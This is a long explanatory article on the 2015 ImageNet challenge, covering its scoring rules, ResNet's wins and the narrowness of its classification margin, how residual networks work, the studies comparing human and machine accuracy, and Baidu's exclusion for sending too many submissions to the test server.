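# The 2015 ImageNet challenge: ResNet's wins, the human comparison and Baidu's exclusion

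## How the ImageNet challenge worked in 2015

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest to see which research team's computer program could best name and locate the objects in a shared set of photographs. It began in 2010 and became the standard test of progress in image recognition. In December 2015 a Microsoft Research Asia team led by Kaiming He won the main tracks with residual networks, or ResNets, a new and very deep kind of neural network. The team's classification error was 3.57%, compared with 5.1% for one trained person on a sample of the test images, and many people have since described this as a machine beating humans at recognising objects. Earlier that year the organisers had asked Baidu, the Chinese internet company, to stay out for 12 months because one of its teams had sent far too many submissions to their test computer.

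The meaning of each figure depends on how the organisers counted errors and on whether the score came from the contest or from the test server, which also ran between contests.

### The photographs and their labels

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs filed under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. The organisers chose 1,000 categories so that none contains another, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explained in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their history of the first five contests. For example, the contest has 120 categories for breeds of dog but none for dogs in general.

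The organisers collected pictures for each category by querying Flickr and other search engines in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object, and kept a picture only if enough workers agreed. When the organisers later checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, or about 0.3%. But the workers had answered a yes-or-no question about one category, so a correctly labelled picture could also fit other categories.

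The 2015 contest provided 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (ImageNet, 2015). Teams trained their systems on the training images and compared designs on the validation images. They had labels for both sets but not for the test images.

None of this had changed since 2012, so scores from 2012 and 2015 refer to the same 100,000 photographs and are easy to compare. By the end of 2015, researchers had therefore spent more than three years trying to do well on the same set of photographs.

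The organisers released the test images but kept the labels secret, and scored the predictions that teams sent back. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that publishing the labels and letting teams score themselves left too much room for fitting a system to the test. Collecting every team's software and running it on unseen images was impractical with so many images. Because teams could learn a little about the hidden labels from each score, the organisers limited how often a team could request one.

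### Top-5 error

For each image a system gives five labels in order of confidence. The image counts as correct if any of the five matches the official label, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which none does. If $C_i$ is the official label of image $i$ and $c_{i1},\dots,c_{i5}$ are the system's guesses, then

$$\text{top-5 error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij},C_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Because the formula takes the smallest of the five values, one match cancels the four misses.

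Systems were allowed five guesses per picture because each picture has only one official label, however many objects it shows. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have been too expensive. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. Five guesses let a system name both fruits, since it has no way to tell which one the organisers chose as the label.

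Five guesses also help a system that is unsure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a Microsoft paper from early that year, noted that some of its system's extra guesses named other objects in the picture, while others reflected doubt between similar classes, such as species of bird. The paper's best single network had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images, but its top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, was 21.59%. The organisers stopped using top-1 error in 2012 because it had put the teams in the same order as top-5 error. That is a good reason when the aim is to rank systems, but a top-5 error of 5% does not mean that a system's first answer matches the official label 95% of the time.

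### Scoring one image for classification and localization

In the localization task, a system attaches a box to each of its five labels. A guess is correct only if the label matches and the box overlaps a real instance of the object by more than 50%. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together.

In an invented example, a photograph 500 pixels wide and 400 high shows a beagle lying on a sofa beside a tennis ball. The official label is "beagle", and the official box around the dog is 200 by 150 pixels, an area of 30,000 pixels. A system's five guesses are "tennis ball", "studio couch", "basset", "beagle" and "collie". The fourth guess matches the label, so the image counts as correctly classified.

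The system's box for "beagle", however, covers only the dog's head and chest. It measures 100 by 100 pixels and lies wholly inside the official box. The shared area is 10,000 pixels and the combined area is 30,000, an overlap of 33%, so the image counts as a localization error. The label and the box have to be right in the same guess, so a "tennis ball" box that fit the dog exactly would not help. A "beagle" box of 180 by 140 pixels inside the official one would have passed, with an overlap of 84%.

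An entry's localization error can therefore never be lower than its classification error, and it can be far higher. In ImageNet's 2014 results, Google's entry, GoogLeNet, won on classification with an error of 6.66% but had a localization error of 60.6% because it did not try to locate the objects. In the 2015 results, a team called ReCeption had a classification error of 3.58% and a localization error of 19.6%.

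### Detection

Detection is a harder task with its own set of pictures. A system has to draw a box around every instance of 200 everyday categories of object and give each box a confidence score. Missed objects, boxes around the wrong thing and duplicate boxes all count against the system.

For each category, the organisers go through the system's boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of all the real objects found so far). Average precision measures how well precision holds up as recall rises, and mean average precision, or mAP, is its average over the 200 categories. Higher scores are better, unlike with the error rates used in the other tasks. The official winner was the team that came first in the most categories, though up to 2014 ranking teams by mAP had always given the same order.

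### The winning errors from 2010 to 2014

Classification error fell every year before ResNet. The figures below, from Russakovsky and colleagues, are for entries that used only the contest's training data.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
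| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |

SuperVision won in 2012 with a convolutional neural network, which learns layers of small image filters from labelled pictures instead of relying on features that people design by hand. The runner-up, which used the older methods, had a much higher error of 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team used a convolutional network.

The categories changed in 2011 and again in 2012, so only the last three rows refer to the same photographs. Chance has little effect on the figures in those rows. The test set has 100,000 images, so one percentage point is 1,000 photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval for GoogLeNet's 6.66% at 6.40% to 6.92%. That interval accounts for chance in which photographs ended up in the test set, but not for mistaken or debatable labels.

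Kaiming He extended these figures to 2015 in the slides he used to present ResNet. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) lists the errors beside the number of layers in each network, which was 8 in the 2012 winner, 22 in GoogLeNet and 152 in ResNet.

### The 2015 rules

Detection and localization were the two main competitions in 2015. The organisers also ran two smaller "taster" competitions: object detection in video, with 30 categories, and scene classification, in which a system identifies which of 401 kinds of place a photograph shows.

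Classifying images into the 1,000 object categories was no longer a separate task. ImageNet (2015) required teams to submit boxes with their labels, but allowed teams not interested in localization to submit the whole image as their box. A whole-image box counted as correct only when the object filled more than half the image, and in the average category it filled about 36%, so these teams had no serious chance in localization.

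The organisers then ranked the same entries twice, by localization error and by classification error. The statement that ResNet "won ImageNet classification" in 2015 means that it ranked first by classification error. The workshop on 17 December covered both in one session, titled "Localization/Classification Challenge" (ImageNet, 2015).

Teams that used only the contest's data competed separately from teams that used outside images or annotations. In 2015 the organisers stopped counting the contest's classification images as outside data for detection teams. The main 2015 detection scores are therefore better compared with GoogLeNet's 2014 mAP of 43.9%, which relied on those images, than with the 37.2% that won the 2014 track without outside data. The comparison is still inexact because the organisers replaced part of the detection test set in 2015.

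Each team could enter up to five algorithms in a competition, and changing only the parameters did not count as a new algorithm. Many of the leading entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained networks. A team's contest score was therefore often better than the score of any of its networks alone.

Entries closed on 13 November, with an extension to 1 December for the video task only. The organisers published the results on 10 December.

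### The contest and the test server

After each contest, the organisers opened a test server that automatically compared submitted answers with the secret labels, so researchers could still get a score on the test images between contests. The server for the 2014 contest opened on 18 August, the same day as the results (ImageNet, 2014). The server for the 2015 contest opened on 28 January 2016, seven weeks after the results.

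The server used the same test images as the contest, but a team could submit, see its score, adjust its system and submit again. In the contest, a team sent in its entries by the deadline and learned its scores when everyone else did. The organisers allowed two submissions a week on the server, a limit that ImageNet (2015) restated in a notice to the research community that May. A team that kept to the limit could still get about a hundred scores in a year, compared with five in the contest.

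Russakovsky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the limit was meant to discourage teams from tuning parameters on the test data, and that they had never had a problem with abuse. A team that tests many nearly identical systems and reports the best result will be selecting partly for luck on these particular photographs, so its score will improve more than its system does. This is called test-set overfitting.

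The records of early 2015 were all set between contests. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015), a Microsoft paper, reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, as evaluated by the ILSVRC server. *Batch Normalization* (2015), a Google paper, followed with 4.82%, also from the server. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan et al., 2015) then reported 4.58% for Baidu. All three figures were below the 5.1% human error, but none was a contest result. The Microsoft paper listed "in competition" and "post-competition" scores separately. The best contest result remained GoogLeNet's 6.66% until December.

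Baidu's breach of the limit of two submissions a week also took place on the server, but the organisers asked the company to stay out of the contest as well. In June, ImageNet (2015) explained that the contest tasks shared some of their data, and that a new Baidu entry might build on what the team had learned from the server.

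## What the competition results and the ResNet experiments show

Microsoft's team came first on all three main measures in December 2015, but its lead ranged from almost nothing to very large. The table gives the best scores from ImageNet's official results among teams that used only the contest's own data.

| Measure | Microsoft | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (top-5 error) | 3.567% | 3.581% (ReCeption, from Google) | 0.014 points |
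| Localization error | 9.02% | 12.29% (Trimps-Soushen) | 3.27 points |
| Detection (mAP, higher is better) | 62.1 | 53.6 (Qualcomm Research) | 8.5 points |

ReCeption was an ensemble of four networks. Its Google team described it as the next generation of Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet. Trimps-Soushen came third in classification with an error of 4.58%, one percentage point higher than the other two teams. Baidu, which the organisers had asked not to enter, does not appear in the results.

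### The classification gap

On the 100,000 test photographs, Microsoft's system made 3,567 mistakes and Google's made 3,581, a gap of 14 photographs.

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the organisers drew another sample of test photographs of the same size. For Microsoft's score it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03567\times(1-0.03567)}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.0006$$

or about 0.06 percentage points. Google's score has practically the same standard error, which is four times the gap between the two.

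Both systems were tested on the same photographs, though, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. A fairer test uses only the photographs that one system got right and the other got wrong. If there were $n$ of these, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{n}$ photographs. A gap of 14 would be at least twice that only if the systems had differed on fewer than about 50 photographs. Two separately designed systems with more than 3,500 mistakes each almost certainly differed on far more. If they had differed on 1,000, the typical chance gap would be about 32.

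Earlier contests had clearer winners. The organisers randomly resampled the test images thousands of times to see how much the scores varied, and found that the difference between the classification winner and the runner-up was statistically significant at the 99.9% level every year from 2012 to 2014. In 2014 GoogLeNet led the University of Oxford's VGG team by 0.66 percentage points, or about 660 photographs.

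Microsoft officially won the classification task, but its win is not evidence that its system would beat Google's on new photographs. Another Microsoft ensemble had an error of 3.69%, which would have put it behind Google. The choice of which networks to combine therefore changed the error by more than the gap between the two companies' best entries.

### The wins in localization and detection

In localization, Microsoft's best entry made about 3,270 fewer mistakes than the runner-up's, a gap more than 30 times the standard error of either score. All three of Microsoft's entries beat every other team's. The winning error fell from 25.3% in 2014 to 9.0% in 2015, and the two figures are directly comparable because both years used the same photographs.

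In detection, Microsoft had the best score in 194 of the 200 object categories. Qualcomm Research won four and a team called CUImage won two. Microsoft also submitted a single-network system, which scored 58.8 mAP and beat every rival's ensemble.

The rise from GoogLeNet's 43.9 mAP in 2014 to ResNet's 62.1 in 2015 is harder to interpret because part of the detection test set was new. ImageNet's download page has a 0.9-gigabyte archive of new test images alongside the main 6-gigabyte archive. If file size is a fair guide, the new images were a small part of the test and probably explain little of the 18-point rise. Comparing ResNet with the other 2015 entries avoids this problem because all the teams were tested on the same images.

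### How far the sweep extended

He and colleagues announced "1st places in all five main tracks" in their workshop slides. Only three of the five were ImageNet tracks, and two of those, classification and localization, ranked the same entries. The other two were detection and segmentation (tracing the outline of each object) in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a separate contest that shared the ImageNet workshop. The Microsoft team scored 37.3 in COCO detection against the runner-up's 33.5, and 28.2 against 25.1 in segmentation.

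The slides also give Microsoft's leads as relative percentages, so "16% better than 2nd" in ImageNet detection is the same result as the 8.5-point lead in the table above.

Other teams won ImageNet's two taster competitions, which He's team did not enter. Among teams that used only the contest's data, CUVideo won 28 of the 30 video detection categories, and WM won scene classification with an error of 16.9%.

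In the outside-data track, Amax, a team from universities in Sydney and Nanjing, won 165 of the 200 detection categories, with 57.8 mAP. The lowest localization error in that track was 12.2%, and the lowest classification error was 4.35%. Microsoft's main entries did better on all three measures, so the split into tracks did not keep Microsoft from facing a stronger team.

### Why adding layers could make a network worse

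The idea behind Microsoft's entries came from a problem with making networks deeper. By 2015 the leading image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers, and deeper ones had generally done better. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a plain network less accurate. They called this degradation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20.

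Overfitting does not explain this. An overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but the 56-layer network had a higher error on the training images too.

Another possible cause was vanishing gradients. A network learns by adjusting its weights according to a signal, the gradient, that travels backward from the output and can shrink to almost nothing as it passes through many layers. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review of the field, lists vanishing gradients among the obstacles to very deep networks before ResNet. But He and colleagues thought them an unlikely cause in their own experiments, because their plain networks used batch normalization, which keeps the signals in each layer within a workable range, and they checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem.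 They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the cause for later research.

Degradation is surprising because a deeper network should always be able to copy a shallower one. If a trained 18-layer network is given 16 more layers that pass on their input unchanged, the resulting 34-layer network has the same outputs and therefore the same training error. So a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist, but the usual training method fails to find it.

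### The residual block

He and colleagues' solution was to make copying easy. Suppose that the best possible output of two neighbouring layers, given an input $x$, is $H(x)$. In a plain network the two layers have to learn $H(x)$ from scratch. In a residual network they learn only the difference between the output and the input, $F(x)=H(x)-x$, and a shortcut then adds the input back:

$$y=F(x)+x,\qquad F(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

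Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two layers, and $\sigma$ is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block applies $\sigma$ once more after the addition. The shortcut adds no weights to learn.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a block receives (3, 5) and the best output is (3.1, 4.9). A plain block has to produce both numbers in full, whereas a residual block needs to produce only the small correction (0.1, −0.1). If all the weights are zero, the plain block outputs (0, 0), which loses everything the earlier layers computed. The residual block outputs (3, 5), which is already nearly right.

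If a residual block should ideally leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the block's weights toward zero. In a plain block, training would have to find weights that make two layers, with $\sigma$ between them, reproduce their input exactly. Kaiming He and colleagues did not expect that leaving the input unchanged would often be ideal, but they hypothesized that the ideal output is usually closer to the input than to zero. It would then be better to start from the input and learn a small correction than to learn the whole output from scratch.

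The researchers found some support in the trained CIFAR-10 networks for the idea that each residual block makes a small change. Layers in residual networks generally produced weaker responses than those in plain networks, and the responses were weaker still in deeper residual networks. This does not prove that small changes made the networks easier to train.

### The controlled comparison

The best evidence that the shortcuts help comes from an experiment that changed little else. Kaiming He and his colleagues built plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, then made a residual version of each by adding a shortcut around every pair of layers. Where the number of channels increased between blocks, they padded the shortcut with zeros. Each residual network therefore had the same depth, width and number of weights as its plain counterpart, and needed almost exactly the same amount of computation.

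They trained all four on ImageNet and measured top-1 error on the 50,000 validation images, averaging each network's predictions over ten crops of every image.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

With 18 layers, the shortcuts made almost no difference to accuracy, though the residual network learned faster at first. With 34 layers, they cut the error by 3.5 points. The extra layers raised the plain network's error and lowered the residual network's, on the training data as well.

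The 0.6-point increase in the deeper plain network's error would be weak evidence by itself, because the table has only one result for each network and a second training run could have come out slightly differently. When He and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network five times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of its error was 0.16 points. But the deeper plain network also had higher training error throughout training, and the same happened on CIFAR-10. The 3.5-point difference between the two 34-layer networks is much too large to attribute to variation between training runs.

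He and colleagues also tried shortcuts that had their own weights. These lowered the 34-layer network's error from 25.03% to 24.52% or 24.19%, depending on how many shortcuts had weights. Most of the benefit therefore came from having shortcuts at all.

For deeper networks, He and colleagues switched to a three-layer block that needs less computation. Its first layer narrows the data, the second processes it and the third widens it again. Top-1 error fell to 22.85% with 50 layers, 21.75% with 101 and 21.43% with 152. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG network of 2014. They did not report ImageNet scores for plain networks of these depths, so the direct comparison between plain and residual networks stops at 34 layers.

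Adding layers did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of the best 110-layer run. Kaiming He and his colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network was very large for such a small dataset.

### The networks behind the 3.57%

The winning entry, with an error of 3.57%, was an ensemble of six residual networks of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers. The result is often wrongly credited to a single 152-layer network, and the chart of winning errors in the team's own slides can give that impression.

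The best single network, with 152 layers, had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images when the team applied it to whole images at five different sizes and averaged the results. With ten crops per image, the same network's error was 5.71%.

The difference between 4.49% and 3.57% only roughly measures what the ensemble added, because the first score comes from the validation images and the second from the test images. The 4.49% was well below the previous best for a single network on the validation images, the 5.71% from Microsoft's work earlier that year. It was also lower than the test errors of all earlier ensembles, including the 4.58% Baidu had reported.

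### ResNet inside an object detector

To see whether the new networks were useful beyond classification, He and colleagues put one inside an existing object detector, Faster R-CNN. The detector first proposes regions of a picture that might contain an object, then decides what is in each. Both steps use features that a classification network extracts from the picture. The team tested the detector with VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, and with the 101-layer ResNet.

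On COCO's validation images, the swap raised the score from 21.2 to 27.2 mAP, a relative gain of 28%. COCO's main score is an average over several overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so tighter boxes score higher. At the 50% requirement alone, which ImageNet uses, the score rose from 41.5 to 48.4.

Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the whole gain to the better network, which is reasonable because they kept the detection method the same. But VGG-16 and the 101-layer ResNet differ in depth, use of batch normalization and shortcuts. The experiment shows that ResNet as a whole produced more useful features, but not how much the shortcuts contributed.

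For its contest entries, the team also refined the predicted boxes in a second pass, gave the detector information about the whole picture and ran it at several image sizes. Together these additions raised the COCO validation score from 27.2 to 32.5, nearly as large a gain as changing the network had produced. The ImageNet detection entry used the same additions and combined three networks, so its 8.5-point lead over Qualcomm reflects the complete system, not residual learning alone.

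In localization, when Microsoft's system was given the correct label and had to find only the box, its error was 13.3%, against 33.1% for the VGG team's system under the same conditions. Microsoft had changed both the network and the method for finding boxes, so the network alone may not explain the improvement. When the system chose its own labels, adding a second stage that rescored and adjusted the boxes cut the single-network version's error from 14.4% to 10.6% on the validation images.

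### Highway networks and the question of priority

Seven months before the ResNet paper, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) introduced shortcuts with gates that learn how much information to let through, and reported that networks with hundreds of layers could be trained this way. A residual block resembles a highway layer with its gates fixed open. Kaiming He and colleagues called the highway work concurrent with their own, but stressed that ResNet's shortcuts have no weights and never close, and that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at depths of more than 100 layers. Jürgen Schmidhuber returned to the question of credit with a timeline of the idea, *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025).

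### ResNet's later standing

The ResNet paper ranked first among the most-cited scientific papers of the century so far, Victoria Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The ranking comes from *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*, a 2025 analysis for *Nature* by Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, which ordered papers published since 2000 by their median position across five citation databases. The paper on SuperVision, the 2012 winner, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

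Papers published in 2023 cited the ResNet paper more than any other, between 19,826 and 33,339 times depending on the database, by *Nature*'s count. Those citations reflect how widely researchers adopted the method, which owes more to the ease of training deep networks with shortcuts than to ResNet's lead of 14 photographs in the contest.

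## What the human labelling studies show

The 5.1% human error rate is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, wrote that GoogLeNet's winning error of 6.7% would make sense only in comparison with a human score. He shared office space with the contest's organisers, which let him produce one. Some years earlier he had done a quicker test of the same kind on CIFAR-10, reaching 94% accuracy when the best program reached 77%. By 2014 the best networks had reached about 92% on CIFAR-10.

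People do not score 100% on ImageNet, partly because classifying an image is harder than the yes-or-no check that produced its label. To label a Border Terrier, Karpathy had to pick that breed out of 1,000 categories.

### The experiment

The annotator saw one photograph beside a list of all the categories, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. Similar categories were next to each other in the list, and he could search for a category by name. For each photograph he chose five categories, the number of guesses the contest allowed.

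Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images, which Russakovsky and colleagues had drawn at random. He averaged about one image a minute. Many took only a moment, but images of some dog breeds or bird species took several minutes of concentrated effort.

He got 5.1% of the photographs wrong, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.022, which means that if the two were equally accurate, the human would lead by at least this much about 2% of the time.

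Their test did not compare Karpathy and GoogLeNet photograph by photograph, but the published totals imply that Karpathy alone was right on 72 photographs and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{118}\approx 11$ on these 118 photographs, and the actual gap was 26. This is good evidence that Karpathy was better at this task than the best program of 2014.

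Both failed on another 30 photographs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have failed on only about five, so some photographs were probably hard for anyone trying to match the official label.

A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 photographs wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came from failing to consider the right category. The annotator's error rate was about seven points higher than Karpathy's, four times the gap between Karpathy and GoogLeNet. It is therefore hard to call either person's score "human performance" without saying how much they had practised.

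Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs. They were both wrong on five, a combined error of 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 4.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues called the 2.4% an "optimistic" human score. It allows up to ten guesses per photograph instead of five, and because the sample is small, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%.

### Different kinds of mistake

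Russakovsky and colleagues went through Karpathy's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 to find the causes. The table lists the main ones.

| Cause of error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the category existed | 18 | — |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | — |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
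| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Mistakes about breeds and species made up 37% of Karpathy's errors, and unfamiliar categories accounted for another 24%. GoogLeNet had trouble recognizing objects that people identify easily, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand. A person who sees a few feathers near a hand can infer that the object is probably a quill.

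Karpathy's 18 errors with unfamiliar categories are weak evidence about his eyesight, since the right label was usually obvious once someone pointed it out. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a set of recommendations for comparing humans and machines, cites the researcher Firestone's distinction between performance (the score on a task) and competence (the underlying ability). The way an experimenter sets up a task can lower a score even when the ability is there.

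The effect could be large here. If Karpathy had known every category and got those 18 photographs right, his error would have been 3.9%. If he had also avoided the four errors he made for lack of example pictures, it would have been 3.6%, practically the same as ResNet's. Karpathy's optimistic estimate, without his "silly errors", was about 3%.

### How the "superhuman" claim began

Kaiming He's team first claimed to have beaten the human score in February 2015, ten months before ResNet won the contest. The claim was based on an earlier ensemble of six networks with an error of 4.94%, described in a paper subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification".

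Kaiming He and his colleagues were more careful in their paper. They explained that the human score came from one trained annotator and 1,500 images, and wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Their system could tell a komondor from other dogs, which most people cannot do. But it made mistakes that people would easily avoid, especially when a picture required understanding the whole scene. It made no errors in 113 categories but was wrong on 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights.

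Google's batch normalization paper then reported a top-5 error of 4.82% and described its system as more accurate than human raters. The ResNet paper, released in December, did not compare its system with people.

Many later accounts still give ResNet the credit. Birchfield's September 2026 textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, calls ResNet the first to beat the human error rate of about 5%. ResNet was the first winner of the yearly contest to do so, but other published results had already done it. Birchfield explains in the preface that an AI model distilled the book from online course notes, so the mistake may repeat a common version of the story. The book also lists an error rate of 2.25% for SENet, the 2017 winner. The organisers retired the classification task after that year's contest.

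### Checking the claim against the 5.1%

Karpathy's score has a margin of error because he labelled only 1,500 photographs. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

$$0.051\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times0.949}{1500}}\approx0.051\pm0.011$$

or about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% and Google's 4.82% are both well inside this range. The first systems said to have surpassed human performance were therefore statistically indistinguishable from Karpathy.

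ResNet's 3.57% error rate is below the range. A system with that error rate would make about 54 mistakes on 1,500 typical test photographs, compared with Karpathy's 76. His photographs do not seem to have been unusually hard, because GoogLeNet's error on them was almost the same as on the full test set. ResNet and Google's ReCeption entry, which had an error rate of 3.58%, both beat Karpathy's score.

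The interval accounts for chance in the choice of photographs but not in the choice of person. Labelling a hundred thousand more photographs would have given a very precise estimate of Karpathy's accuracy but no information about anyone else's. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, noted that machine-learning researchers had no agreed framework for measuring human performance in these comparisons.

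*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Russakovsky and colleagues had reported much of this in 2014, along with the second annotator's 12.0% error rate. Karpathy's public version of the labelling page attributed the 5.1% to "our best annotators" after "a lot of training". Other people left out most of these details when they shortened the result to "human error is 5.1%".

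### Pictures with more than one right answer

Both Karpathy and ResNet had to match one official label per photograph, and that label was often only one of several reasonable answers. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images. They used a varied group of networks to suggest labels for each image. Where the networks did not all agree with the official label, five crowd workers judged whether each suggestion was right.

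About 29% of the relabelled images either showed several objects or fitted categories that mean the same thing. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". By 2020, several networks' predictions matched the new labels more often than the official labels did.

A network can also learn which of several correct labels the organisers tended to choose. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that chose at random among the correct labels would match the official one in about 30% of these pictures. Two of the best networks matched it in 71%, and VGG-16, from 2014, matched it in 60%. The networks had learned the organisers' labelling habits from hundreds of training pictures per category, whereas Karpathy had 13 examples of each.

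Allowing five guesses reduces this advantage, and Beyer and colleagues studied mainly first guesses, so their results do not show how much labelling habits helped ResNet reach its 3.57% error rate. The results suggest that the early progress was mostly real. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the official labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of their networks, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

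### Five people with one guess each

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a much larger human comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) and changed the scoring. They objected that allowing five guesses can make fine distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be sure of a match.

The researchers allowed one guess per image and used multi-label accuracy, which counts a guess as correct if it matches any label reviewers accept. To find those labels, three of the researchers spent three months checking 182,597 predictions by 72 networks on about 40,000 images. They found more than one correct label for 18% of the validation images.

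Five people then trained for the test, using 3,000 other images and exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. During the test they could use the guide and 100 example pictures per category. Each person labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's authors had already collected by nearly the same method. The work took a median of 36 hours.

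| Multi-label accuracy | Original images | New images | Objects only, original | Objects only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Five people (lowest to highest) | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% | 96.7–99.8% |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, did worse than all five people, by 8 to 13 percentage points on the original images. Microsoft's winning entry combined six networks and would have been more accurate, so this result does not test it directly. But Shankar and colleagues also put their five labellers 3 to 9 points ahead of the early 2015 systems behind the first claims of superhuman accuracy. Those systems had narrowly beaten the human result under the contest's rules, but fell behind when the comparison used one guess and fairer labels.

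The best network, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored about the same as the people on the original images. The top human scorer beat it by 1.8 points (p = 0.037). People did much better on objects than on animals. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, all of them of animals and nine of them of dogs. All 72 networks got the same 27 photographs wrong, 19 of which showed objects.

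One weakness of the study is that its five labellers also wrote it. They helped to decide which answers were correct, and used their own guide to the categories when they took the test. Three of them had already reviewed the test images, though they waited six months before they began training. The other two had not seen the images, and one of them had the highest score on the original set. Even so, all five were researchers who had spent months on ImageNet's categories, so they were no more typical of people in general than Karpathy was.

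### The drop on new photographs

People's scores on the new and old photographs differed by less than one percentage point. Every network did worse on the new ones, typically by 5 to 8 points. Shankar and colleagues concluded that small changes in the source of the pictures are a problem for networks but not for people.

Networks lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 under ordinary top-1 scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of this drop to the larger number of pictures with several valid labels. This is a good objection to the top-1 figures but a weaker one to the human comparison, because Shankar and colleagues accepted every label that their reviewers considered correct, and the networks' accuracy still fell.

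### When networks caught up with the best person

Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, compared two newer networks with the most accurate of the five people. They first examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the networks, ViT-3B, had made on 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the network's answer was right or debatable, or the official label was faulty. The paper's title refers to an image of unbaked dough that the network had labelled a bagel.

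They then rescored both networks and the person on the 1,000 original images from the 2020 test.

| Multi-label accuracy | All images | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

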